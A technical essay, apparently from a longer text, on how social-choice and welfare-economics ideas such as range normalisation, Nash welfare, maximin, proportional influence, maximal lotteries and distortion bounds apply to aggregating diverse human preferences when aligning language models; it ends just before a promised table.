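Harsanyi thought that people could compare one person's utility with another's. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his view, people's utility functions differ because of their upbringing, experience and genes. If a general psychological law connects these characteristics with utility, we can use it to estimate how much someone gains. The estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make them meaningless. He admits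 that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of very esoteric art enjoy it as much as they claim. He also distinguishes comparing differences in utility, which a sum requires, from comparing levels, which maximin requires because it has to identify who is worst off.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. A developer would have trouble measuring this through a chat interface. Most practical proposals instead fix the units by a rule.

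### Putting everyone on the same range

The simplest rule is range normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1. Economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. The rescaling doesn't change the mild case. In the strong case it doubles the utilities of the 40, so the totals become 60 for A, 46 for B and 20 for C. B still wins the mild case and A still wins the strong one, but the winner no longer depends on arbitrary units.

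Peitler and Schlag derive this rule by relaxing Arrow's framework. They keep Harsanyi's requirements, add that the rule must treat people alike, and show that the impossibility remains if two further conditions both hold in full:

- preferences about unavailable alternatives can't affect the result
- removing alternatives from the menu, the set of available ones, can't change how the rest compare

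They then weaken one condition at a time by restricting it to "comparable" alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. Weakening the condition about the menu leads uniquely to a sum that measures each person's range over the menu. Weakening the condition about unavailable alternatives leads uniquely to a sum that measures each person's range over all possible alternatives in the setting. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people.

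An example from David Pearce shows why the choice of range matters. Four of five children would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, but the fifth child dies under the first plan and recovers under the second. If the range covers only these two plans, each child's utility is 0 under one and 1 under the other, so the sum amounts to a majority vote and the fifth child loses by 4 to 1. If the range also includes possible plans under which each of the other children dies, one toy becomes a tiny fraction of their range, and the plan that saves the fifth child has the higher sum.

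A wide range therefore seems better, but somebody has to decide how wide. Suppose we add a response D to the strong case. The 60 give D a utility of −9, while the 40 give it the same utility as A. After normalisation, the 60 value A at 1, B at 0.91, C at 0.9 and D at 0. A's total is still 60, but B's rises from 46 to about 95. B now wins because the 60 strongly object to a response that nobody would choose. With a language model, the list of terrible responses one could include has no natural end.

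Normalisation can also hide differences in how much each person has at stake. If utilities are normalised over only the answers to one prompt, the student who needs the Pell Grant and the one who would rather not read about it both get a range of 1.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, try to avoid common units altogether. In their setting, a system moves between states by taking actions, and people agree on how this world works but have different rewards. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, so even perfect observation of their behaviour can't reveal the scale. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use each person's ranking of all possible policies:

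1. Describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. All the possible lists of frequencies together form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions.
2. For each person, work out a policy's expected reward, which is a weighted sum of these frequencies.
3. Find the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that are no better for that person. This share is the policy's volume rank, and rescaling the person's rewards doesn't affect it.
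4. Combine the volume ranks with a voting rule. The Borda version adds them up, while the max-quantile rule makes the lowest one as high as possible.

They prove that some policy always has a volume rank of at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) for everyone. The policy at the centre of the polytope achieves this, because any flat cut through the centre of such a solid leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. But this policy takes no account of what anyone wants and may be a poor one, so the max-quantile rule searches for a better one.

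For a single prompt with three responses, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". In the mild case, the policies that are as good for the 60 as always B form a line from corner B to a point nine-tenths of the way from C to A. 90 per cent of the triangle lies on the worse side of this line, so B's volume rank for the 60 is 0.9, the same as its normalised utility. The volume rank equals the normalised utility at every corner, so the Borda version agrees with range normalisation in both cases if we consider only policies that always give the same response.

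The two methods differ on mixtures. The Borda version gives B 93 per cent of the time in the mild case and 60 per cent in the strong case, and A the rest of the time. Volume ranks aren't linear in the policy's probabilities, so adding them up means dropping Harsanyi's premise that the social objective maximises expected utility, but it also means the method can favour randomising, as Diamond wanted. The max-quantile rule also gives B about 60 per cent of the time in the strong case, but it would do so even if one group had 99 members and the other had 1, because it ignores how many people share a view.

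Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses, and the size of their penalties for incidents depends on a randomly drawn scale. The table gives averages over ten runs, with each person's result rescaled to between 0 and 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the results.

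| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same people | Gini, 10 people with random warehouses | Nash welfare, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The volume-based rules did much better on both measures, and the plain sum gave almost no weight to one person's preferences. But the plain sum was likely to do badly because it added rewards on random scales, while the table reports results on a common range. The experiment doesn't include a sum of range-normalised rewards, which would have been a harder test for the volume-based rules.

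The simulation had 243 states and 6 actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms. When there are many responses, most policies in the polytope are also close to average for everyone, and faster computation wouldn't solve this problem. With 10,000 responses whose utilities for some person are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a policy with an expected utility of 0.51 ranks above more than 99.9 per cent of policies for that person. Volume ranks would then barely distinguish it from a policy with a utility of 0.9. Computing volume ranks also requires knowing each person's utilities up to a change of scale, which a developer can't learn from only a few comparisons per annotator.

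## Fairness between people: maximin, Nash welfare and proportional influence

In the strong case of the 60/40 example, maximizing an equally weighted sum of utilities means always choosing A. Each of the 60 users then gets a utility of 1, and each of the other 40 gets 0. Whether this is unfair depends on the definition of fairness.

The sum satisfies equal treatment because it counts everyone's utility in the same way. Priority to the worse off means a gain matters more when it goes to someone who has less. Always choosing A does badly by this standard, since the 40 end up with the least and get no extra weight for it. Proportional influence means 40 per cent of users should determine roughly 40 per cent of what the model does, but here they determine none of it.

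The differences between these ideas grow if the group is one user in a hundred instead of 40. Strict priority to the worse off protects that user as much as it protected the 40. Proportional influence gives the user about one answer in a hundred. Equal treatment is compatible with either policy, and also with ignoring the user completely.

### A family of welfare functions

Utilitarian welfare, Nash welfare and maximin all treat people equally, but they differ in how much priority they give to the worse off. Utilitarian welfare adds up people's utilities, Nash welfare multiplies them, and maximin looks only at the lowest. If utilities are positive and comparable between people, all three belong to one family, in which a number α sets the aversion to inequality:

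sum over people of u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0, the formula is the ordinary sum of utilities. At α = 1 it is undefined, but its limit ranks options by the sum of the logarithms of utility, which gives the same ranking as the product of utilities. As α grows without bound, the ranking approaches maximin.

A standard result in welfare economics derives this family from axioms. With three or more people, it contains every continuous ranking of utilities that meets these conditions:

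- Anonymity: swapping two people's utilities changes nothing.
- Pareto: if someone gains and nobody loses, welfare rises.
- Separability: people whose utility is the same under two options don't affect how the options compare.
- Common scale: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.
- Transfer: moving some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never lowers welfare.

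Maximin is only a limiting case. It violates the Pareto condition as stated here, because it gives no weight to gains for anyone but the worst-off person. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It meets all the listed conditions but isn't continuous.

In this family, only utilitarian welfare gives the same ranking when we add a constant to one person's utilities, so it doesn't need a common zero point. Nash welfare is the only member whose ranking stays the same when we multiply one person's utilities by a positive number, so it doesn't need a common unit. Maximin requires comparing who is worse off than whom, but not by how much.

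### Three lotteries for the 60/40 example

In the strong case, each of the 60 values A at 1 and B at 0.1, while each of the 40 values A at 0 and B at 0.5. The policy has no reason to produce C, because everyone prefers B. If it produces A with probability p and B otherwise, each of the 60 has an expected value of 0.1 + 0.9p, and each of the 40 has an expected value of 0.5(1 − p).

Moving from always B to always A gains the 60 a total of 54 units and costs the 40 a total of 20. The sum therefore keeps rising until p = 1. Nash welfare divides each of these totals by the utility that a member of the group already has, so its best p satisfies

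54 / (0.1 + 0.9p) = 20 / [0.5(1 − p)]

which gives p = 5/9. Maximin sets the two groups' utilities equal, which gives p = 2/7. The table adds two intermediate values of α.

| Objective | Probability of A | Utility of each of the 60 | Utility of each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 52.5 |
| Nash (α = 1) | 5/9 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 44.9 |
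| α = 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 40.3 |
| Maximin | 2/7 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 35.7 |

For each unit that the 40 gain, the 60 lose a total of 2.7 units. Under Nash welfare, the 40 gain about 9 units and the 60 lose 24. Under maximin, the 40 gain about 14 and the 60 lose 39, so total welfare falls by 40 per cent. If that loss seems too large, that is a reason to choose a smaller α, but not necessarily α = 0.

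A lottery scores highest here under all these objectives except the plain sum, as Diamond's objection to Harsanyi suggested it should. But applying the objectives to each prompt separately can be wasteful. Suppose that on one prompt the first group values its favourite response at 1 and the second group values its own at 0.2, and that on another prompt these values are reversed. Neither group gets anything from the other's favourite. Applying maximin to each prompt separately gives each group 1/6 per prompt, or 1/3 in total. Applying it to the totals instead gives each group its favourite response on the prompt it cares more about, for a total of 1.

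Maximising Nash welfare also gives groups a form of proportional influence. If a share s of people all have the same utilities, they get at least s times the utility of their favourite response. To prove this, we divide each person's utility from any response y by their expected utility from the policy that maximises Nash welfare. The average of these ratios can't exceed 1, because otherwise a small shift of probability towards y would raise the sum of logarithms. The group contributes s times its ratio to this average, so its ratio is at most 1/s, and the result follows when y is the group's favourite response. Here the 60 get exactly 0.6 × 1, and the 40 get 0.22, slightly more than 0.4 × 0.5.

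This guarantee depends on where we set the zero of each person's utility scale. Adding 0.5 to all of the 40 people's utilities doesn't change their preferences, but Nash welfare then always chooses A, and maximin chooses A 64 per cent of the time instead of 29. If we double their utilities instead, Nash welfare still chooses A 5/9 of the time, but maximin chooses it 47 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to give priority to the worse off has to defend a way of measuring who is worse off.

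### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the maximin objective to language models. They argue that a single reward model can't serve groups with different preferences. When the data pool several groups, the reward fits the average of their choice probabilities, and for a group that makes up a share η of the population, they derive the bound

distance from the group's own reward parameters ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

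Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the response features. The bound is highest for small, unusual groups. The paper then derives a lower bound on how much less reward such a group gets than it would from a policy trained for it alone, and calls this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF.

The result is a weaker objection to single rewards in particular than its name suggests. If two groups have different ideal policies, any one policy, including one trained by maximin, must fall short for at least one of them. The theorem is better read as showing that pooling puts more of the shortfall on small groups.

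Their own method has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups by what they choose:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle down.

This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit a mixture when the component behind each data point is unknown. The data must identify which labels came from the same annotator, but need not include the annotator's age, country or politics. The second stage trains one policy. Each step finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Because the average covers all prompts,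 high reward on some prompts can offset a group's low reward on others.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin policy produced reviews that were positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly as the mix of users changed:

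| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so even at 2:1 the reward model is no better than a coin for the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared policies by how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose their answers over the original model's. Averaged over three pairs of groups, single-reward policies trained on 10:1 data won 55 per cent of the time for the majority and 45 per cent for the minority. The maximin policies won about 57 per cent for both. But the maximin policies used reward models trained on an even split of users, so single-reward training on 1:1 data is the fairer comparison. Those single-reward policies won 55 and 53 per cent of the time, about 1 and 4 points less than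 maximin. With 50 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evidence for maximin's advantage is suggestive at best.

It is also odd that the majority loses nothing. This is probably because these preferences don't conflict much. A review can be both positive and short, but no response can be both A and B. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the drawbacks of maximin when one group's gain is another's loss.

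*MPO* (2025) says that MaxMin-RLHF and methods that maximise a weighted combination of several rewards both have notable practical limitations, and proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step instead. The two approaches are closely related, because a maximin policy also maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. In the strong case, counting each of the 40 as 2.7 times as important as each of the 60 makes A and B equally good. The weights alone don't determine the lottery, though, because every mixture of A and B then has the same weighted sum.

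### Which groups, and how small?

The result of maximin over groups depends heavily on who is in each group. Suppose a developer groups users by country, and each of two countries has 30 of the 60 and 20 of the 40. Both countries then have the same average utilities, so maximin chooses whatever the sum chooses. The model always produces A, and the 40 get nothing even though the two countries are treated equally.

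Grouping people by their choices avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the number of groups. If there are two reward models and three camps, the smallest camp will probably be grouped with whichever larger one fits it best, and its distinct preferences are lost from the objective. Learning a separate reward for every small camp takes more data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) adds that people's preferences shift with context, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

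Very fine groups cause the opposite problem. Add to the strong case one user who gets nothing from A or B and only 0.05 from some response D, which nobody else values at all. Under maximin, the model now produces D 88 per cent of the time, and everyone's utility falls to about 0.04. Maximin favours the person who is hardest to please, because that person stays the worst off whatever the model does. Under Nash welfare, counted by people, the model produces D about 1 per cent of the time, which seems far more sensible.

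Learned rewards make it harder to identify who is worst off. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any predicted choice. A group that chooses inconsistently also gets smaller gaps between its rewards, whether or not it cares less about the outcomes. Maximin is easier to defend when there is an independent measure of harm, as there might be if some users are at risk of getting dangerous medical advice, than when the only evidence is a set of separately fitted reward models.

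### Influence in proportion to numbers

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and produces that person's favourite response. Despite its name, it gives everyone equal power. In the 60/40 example, it produces A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Each of the 60 then gets 0.64 in the strong case and each of the 40 gets 0.2. This is close to the Nash result, but the rule doesn't require knowing anyone's utilities. People also have no reason to misreport their favourite.

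However, random dictatorship ignores every preference below first place. In the earlier example, where half of users prefer a long answer and half a short one, it never gives the medium answer that everyone likes almost as much as their favorite, whereas maximizing Nash welfare always does. Random dictatorship gives each group its share of the answers, but both groups would benefit more from always getting the medium one.

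Pairwise comparisons don't even determine what the shares should be. Suppose half of users rank long over medium over short, and the other half have the opposite ranking. Every win rate is 50 per cent. The win rates are the same if half rank medium over long over short and the other half have the opposite ranking. But medium is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the population's favourite in the second. Random dictatorship would treat the two populations differently, while any rule that uses only win rates has to treat them the same.

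Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, look for the best approximation. People whose favourite is y prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed y's lowest win rate against any other response. The paper's rule gives each response a probability proportional to this lowest win rate. In the 60/40 example, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities, and they match random dictatorship exactly.

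When the lowest win rates add up to more than 1, the rule is only roughly proportional. A response that is the favourite of a share w of people gets a probability of at least w divided by that sum. In the example with the long, medium and short answers, each answer has a lowest win rate of 0.5 and gets a probability of 1/3, so a group making up half the population could get its favourite only a third of the time instead of half. A developer can calculate the sum from the comparisons to find out how strong the guarantee is.

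Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no rule based on win rates can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every case. This is because, if every win rate is 50 per cent, some response gets a probability of at most 1/M, yet half the population could still like it best. With 20 responses, the guarantee is at most a tenth of the proportional share. A language model has a practically endless number of possible responses, so the worst-case guarantee is almost zero, and the rule's value depends on real preferences being more informative than those in this example.

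They also prove that the rule is Pareto efficient for single responses, that raising a response in someone's ranking never lowers its probability, and that a group with a share w of the population can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. But near-duplicates are a problem here too. If we add a paraphrase of B and users are evenly split between it and the original, both versions have a lowest win rate of 0.4. A's probability then falls from 60 to 43 per cent, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

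Proportionality also rules out always following the majority. If the policy must always choose A because A is the Condorcet winner, the 40 people who prefer B get no share. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the rule gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing the response whose lowest win rate against any other response is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With the parameter at zero, every film got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share, and the policy beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time. RLHF won 78 per cent of the time, but it gave no probability to at least one film that had supporters.

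The results for language models are weaker. On questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated evaluators, the most proportional version of a model fine-tuned under the new rule gave one colour only 9 per cent of its proportional share, while DPO gave one colour almost nothing. On ordinary instructions, where the simulated groups wanted different levels of expertise, the new rule and DPO performed almost the same, at 14 and 13 per cent. When the groups differed in preferred style, the figures were 50 per cent under the new rule and 38 per cent under DPO.

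### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can also preserve the disagreement by training several reward models. Halpern and colleagues call a weighted set of rewards pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the rewards that favour one response have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. Two rewards are enough for the 60/40 example, one with weight 0.6 that ranks A over B over C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks B over C over A. Together they reproduce every win rate, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores could do. The developer trains a policy for each reward and can then let users choose a policy, show answers from all of them, or pick one at random according to the weights.

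The method doesn't need predefined groups or annotator identities. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general, even for one prompt with known win rates. An approximately calibrated set can be small, for the same reason that opinion polls can use small samples. If we draw k people at random and use their rewards, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k), regardless of population size. With 25 rewards, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

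Halpern and colleagues also score each reward by how often it disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair, and prove that removing the worst outliers does limited harm to calibration. Removing outliers is nearly the opposite of maximin, which gives the most attention to the people who are hardest to satisfy. A reward counts as an outlier in the theorem only if its disagreement rate is well over twice the lowest achievable. In the 60/40 example, the minority's reward disagrees 40 per cent of the time and the majority's 27 per cent, so the minority's would not be removed, but the reward of a small group with strong and unusual objections might be.

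In the experiments, the sets of rewards had a lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, since it must treat a 60/40 split as 100 to 0. A more serious limitation is that calibration doesn't ensure that favourites get their proportional share. When every win rate is 50 per cent, one calibrated pair of rewards has long and short as its favourites, while another has medium and short. The two pairs lead to quite different policies, and the data give no reason to choose between them.

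### What fairness costs in total welfare

How much welfare these rules sacrifice depends on the population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures this sacrifice with real preferences, for models that choose between two options. Each person's utility is again a weighted sum of an option's features. The paper summarises a model by its impact, a vector of how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver, on average, than a coin toss would. Suppose a food charity's model picks recipients who are, on average, 0.3 units poorer and 0.2 units further away than those a coin toss would pick. Someone with a weight of 2 on poverty and −1 on distance gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 in utility.

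Welfare is linear in a model's impact, though not in its parameters. The possible impacts form a convex solid with flat faces, so maximising total welfare means finding the point furthest in the direction of people's average weights. The paper proves that each impact inside the solid corresponds to exactly one setting of the relevant parameters, while a model reaches the corners only in the limit, as its choices become more deterministic. A developer who knows which impact they want can therefore find a model that delivers it.

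This makes it easy to add a limit on harm. The developer solves a linear program that maximises total welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor. The solution also maximises a weighted sum of welfare in which people at their floor get extra weight and everyone else keeps their original weight. Raising a common floor as far as possible gives maximin, with ties broken in favour of total welfare. A floor can also apply to a group's average welfare.

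In the strong case of the 60/40 example, guaranteeing each of the 40 at least 0.2 means producing A 60 per cent of the time, which lowers total welfare from 60 to 46.4. Raising this floor by a further 0.1 lowers total welfare by another 6.8, and this rate holds up to the maximin lottery. In larger problems, the loss per step can grow as the floor rises, but it never shrinks. A floor is probably easier to explain to users than a value of α, because it is the minimum each of them can count on.

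The paper estimated individual preferences from four sets of human choices: who should get a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, which of two model responses is better, and whom a self-driving car should spare. The model-response data cover 2,387 annotators, but the food data cover only 19 people involved with the charity. The table shows the loss from random dictatorship as a share of the best possible improvement over a coin toss. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17. As a benchmark, the last column shows what the loss would be if the same amount were at stake in every choice and the majority's option always had the higher total welfare.

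| Choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Loss with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 34% |
| Model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% | 40% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 48% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 59% |

The actual losses are all well below the benchmark, so people must agree more on the choices where more is at stake. In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, but this pattern doesn't generally arise in these data.

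The loss is higher for food distribution than for model responses, even though the 19 people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against a recipient. Two people who both favor poorer and nearer recipients can still disagree when the poorer recipient is further away.

Some of the measured disagreement is probably noise. The fitted preferences correctly predicted 88 per cent of people's other choices for kidneys but only 60 per cent for trolley problems. Errors in estimating each person's weights look like differences between people, so the 41.8 per cent loss may be too high. The measure of total welfare is also debatable, because people who choose more consistently get larger fitted weights and so count for more.

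The paper also proves that ordinary RLHF can be proportional. If training and use involve the same mix of choices, the fitted model gives each person the same expected welfare as picking a random annotator for each choice and copying that annotator's answer. Kim and colleagues find that RLHF violates proportionality, but they analyse a policy that always produces the response with the highest reward, whereas the model here chooses each option with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to it. With a small penalty weight λ, RLHF comes close to always producing the top-scoring response. Much of the disproportion in RLHF may therefore come from optimising the reward too strongly rather than from fitting it.

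On the model responses, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximizing total welfare all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a welfare floor for each annotator prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors were raised. Most of that loss came from meeting the floors of a few annotators, which lowered everyone else's welfare.

That concentration is a weakness of floors for individuals. Suppose the floor is zero, so that nobody may do worse than under a coin toss, and two people have exactly opposite weights. Whatever one gains the other loses, so both must end up at zero, and the model can't act on anything they disagree about, even if a thousand other people side with one of them. The developer can set the floor somewhat below zero or apply it to groups. A group floor restricts the model less because one unusual person has little effect on a group's average,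 but like maximin it depends on how the developer draws the groups.

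## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are seen

Fairness rules give up some total welfare on purpose, but even a method that aims only for the highest average utility can lose welfare, because comparisons don't fully show how strongly people feel. Suppose 20 per cent of users prefer response x to response y by 1 unit of utility, the other 80 per cent prefer y by 0.1, and all of them have a choice sharpness β of 5. The first group picks x 99 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent, so x's win rate is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 50 per cent. The data look like a tie, but x is better by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 units on average.

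If we swap x and y, the win rate is still about 50 per cent, but now y is better. A population that doesn't care either way also produces a win rate of 50 per cent. Win rates therefore don't identify average utility, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A utility gap of 0.1 raises someone's chance of picking their preferred response by 12 points, from 50 to 62 per cent. A gap ten times as large raises it by 49 points, only about four times as much. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear only if choice probabilities rose linearly with utility gaps, because the win rate would then depend only on the average gap. If people always pick the response they prefer, the size of a gap has no effect on the win rate.

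### Distortion

Distortion measures how much welfare can be lost because this information is missing. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population the method achieves half the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve.

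Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006 for voters who rank the alternatives without error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) recount in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the Borda count has infinite distortion for such voters, even if each voter's utilities must add up to 1. In the earlier example where half of users want a long answer and half want a short one, the medium answer wins the Borda count. But if users value their favourite at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0, the medium answer is nearly worthless to everyone.

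Plurality voting does better on this measure. With m alternatives, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them gets a utility of at least 1/m from it. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², so its distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule can improve on order m², and even randomised rules have a distortion of at least order √m. The classic framework therefore favours plurality, which Gölz and colleagues regard as a drawback because few social choice theorists would recommend it. These bounds grow with m, so they guarantee little for a language model, which has practically endless possible responses.

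### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority margins. We can find one by treating the choice as a game. Write M(y, z) for the margin by which y beats z:

M(y, z) = P(y preferred to z) − P(z preferred to y)

Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses y and the second chooses z, the first gains M(y, z) and the second loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that guarantees a player who draws from it an average gain of at least zero, whatever the opponent does.

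John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a lottery exists whenever the list of responses is finite. Under the theorem, each player has a best result they can guarantee, and the two results add up to zero. Since both players face the same game, their results are equal, so both must be zero.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery is to choose it every time, because any lottery that includes other responses loses to it on average. If there isn't one, the lottery chooses randomly among several responses. In the earlier example with 23 voters, X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7. The maximal lottery chooses X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z with 1/11. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so Y gets the most because the margin between Z and X is the widest.

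*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues for replacing RLHF with this rule. The rule suits language models because it produces a probability distribution over responses, which is what a language model already is. It needs only win rates, and it follows the majority when the majority is consistent and mixes responses when there is a cycle. RLHF gives the responses in a symmetric cycle equal scores in theory, but random variation in training will put one slightly ahead, and strong optimisation then favours that response arbitrarily. The paper cites a proof by Brandl and Brandt that, among rules that produce lotteries, only maximal lotteries satisfy the main conditions of Arrow's theorem once those are restated for lotteries. In the paper's controlled experiments, this approach followed majorities better than standard RLHF and was less sensitive to irrelevant alternatives.

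Exact duplicates don't affect the outcome either, an advantage over Borda. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however close they are. If users split evenly between A and a paraphrase of it, the model can divide A's probability between the two versions in any way. If 50.1 per cent prefer the paraphrase, it gets all of that probability.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to whole policies. The developer trains a model to predict the win rate for any pair of responses, instead of giving each response a score. The policy then plays against versions of itself and learns to produce responses that win more often. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy. Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a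 policy π facing an opponent π′ maximises

P(π's response preferred to π′'s) − λ × KL(π, reference) + λ × KL(π′, reference)

Without the penalties, the equilibrium for a single prompt is a maximal lottery.

In the 60/40 example with users who always pick what they prefer, the maximal lottery always chooses A. In the mild case, A gives a total utility of 60 and B would give 94, so the maximal lottery loses 36 per cent. Borda chooses B, which is best in the mild case but gives 26 instead of 60 in the strong case, a loss of 57 per cent. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only rankings and always chooses one response must get one case wrong.

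### What noisy choices reveal

Gölz and colleagues replace these error-free voters with users who choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model. All users have utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β. Take the 60/40 example with β = 5. In the mild case, the 60 hardly care whether they get A or B, so they pick A over B only 62 per cent of the time. The 40 almost always pick B, so B wins 62 per cent of its comparisons with A. In the strong case, A wins 62 per cent. Both Borda and the maximal lottery now choose the better response in both cases, because how consistently people choose partly reflects how strongly they feel.

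They don't reveal everything, as x and y showed, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss is limited. The proof places the logistic curve between two straight lines. The curve is steepest where the utility gap is zero, with a slope of β/4. Averaged over the range from no gap to a gap of 1, its slope is lower. Call this average slope s, which equals σ(β) − ½, where σ is the logistic function as before. If a user prefers x to y, the chance that they pick x is at most ½ plus β/4 times the gap. If they prefer y, the chance is at most ½ minus s times the gap. Since β/4 is at least as large as s, and utilities can't be negative, the following holds for every user:

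chance of picking x over y − ½ ≤ (β/4) × u(x) − s × u(y)

Averaging over users gives

win rate of x over y − ½ ≤ (β/4) × (average utility of x) − s × (average utility of y)

So if x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, then y's average utility is at most D times x's, where

D = (β/4) / s = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The guarantee for NLHF follows from the inequality. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy the opponent could use, including the one with the highest average utility, so the best policy's average utility is at most D times the equilibrium policy's. This bound holds for any number of responses and any mix of pairs in the data. If training limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, both players face the same limit and the proof still works, but the comparison is then with the best policy within that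 limit.

No method can guarantee a better ratio from one comparison per user when there are many responses. In the population with x and y, suppose x is worth 1 to the 20 per cent, y is worth 0.1 to the 80 per cent, and each is worth nothing to everyone else. Their average utilities are 0.2 and 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. Now add many other responses with the same utilities as y. Every win rate is about 50 per cent, so a method can't identify x from the data, and if it guesses it will nearly always miss x. Lowering the majority's utilities, and shrinking the minority to keep the win rates near 50 per cent, brings the ratio up to D, which is 2.53 at β = 5.

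If each user makes several comparisons, a complex rule might identify x from patterns within each user's answers. The lower bound then applies only to rules that give a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) no more probability than it would have if all responses were equally likely. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

When there is no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF always produces the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues find that its distortion lies between order β and order β². The upper bound is D² because the proof uses the inequality twice, once to compare the Borda winner with the average response in the pool and once to compare it with the best response. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. The table gives the values of Gölz and colleagues' formulas.

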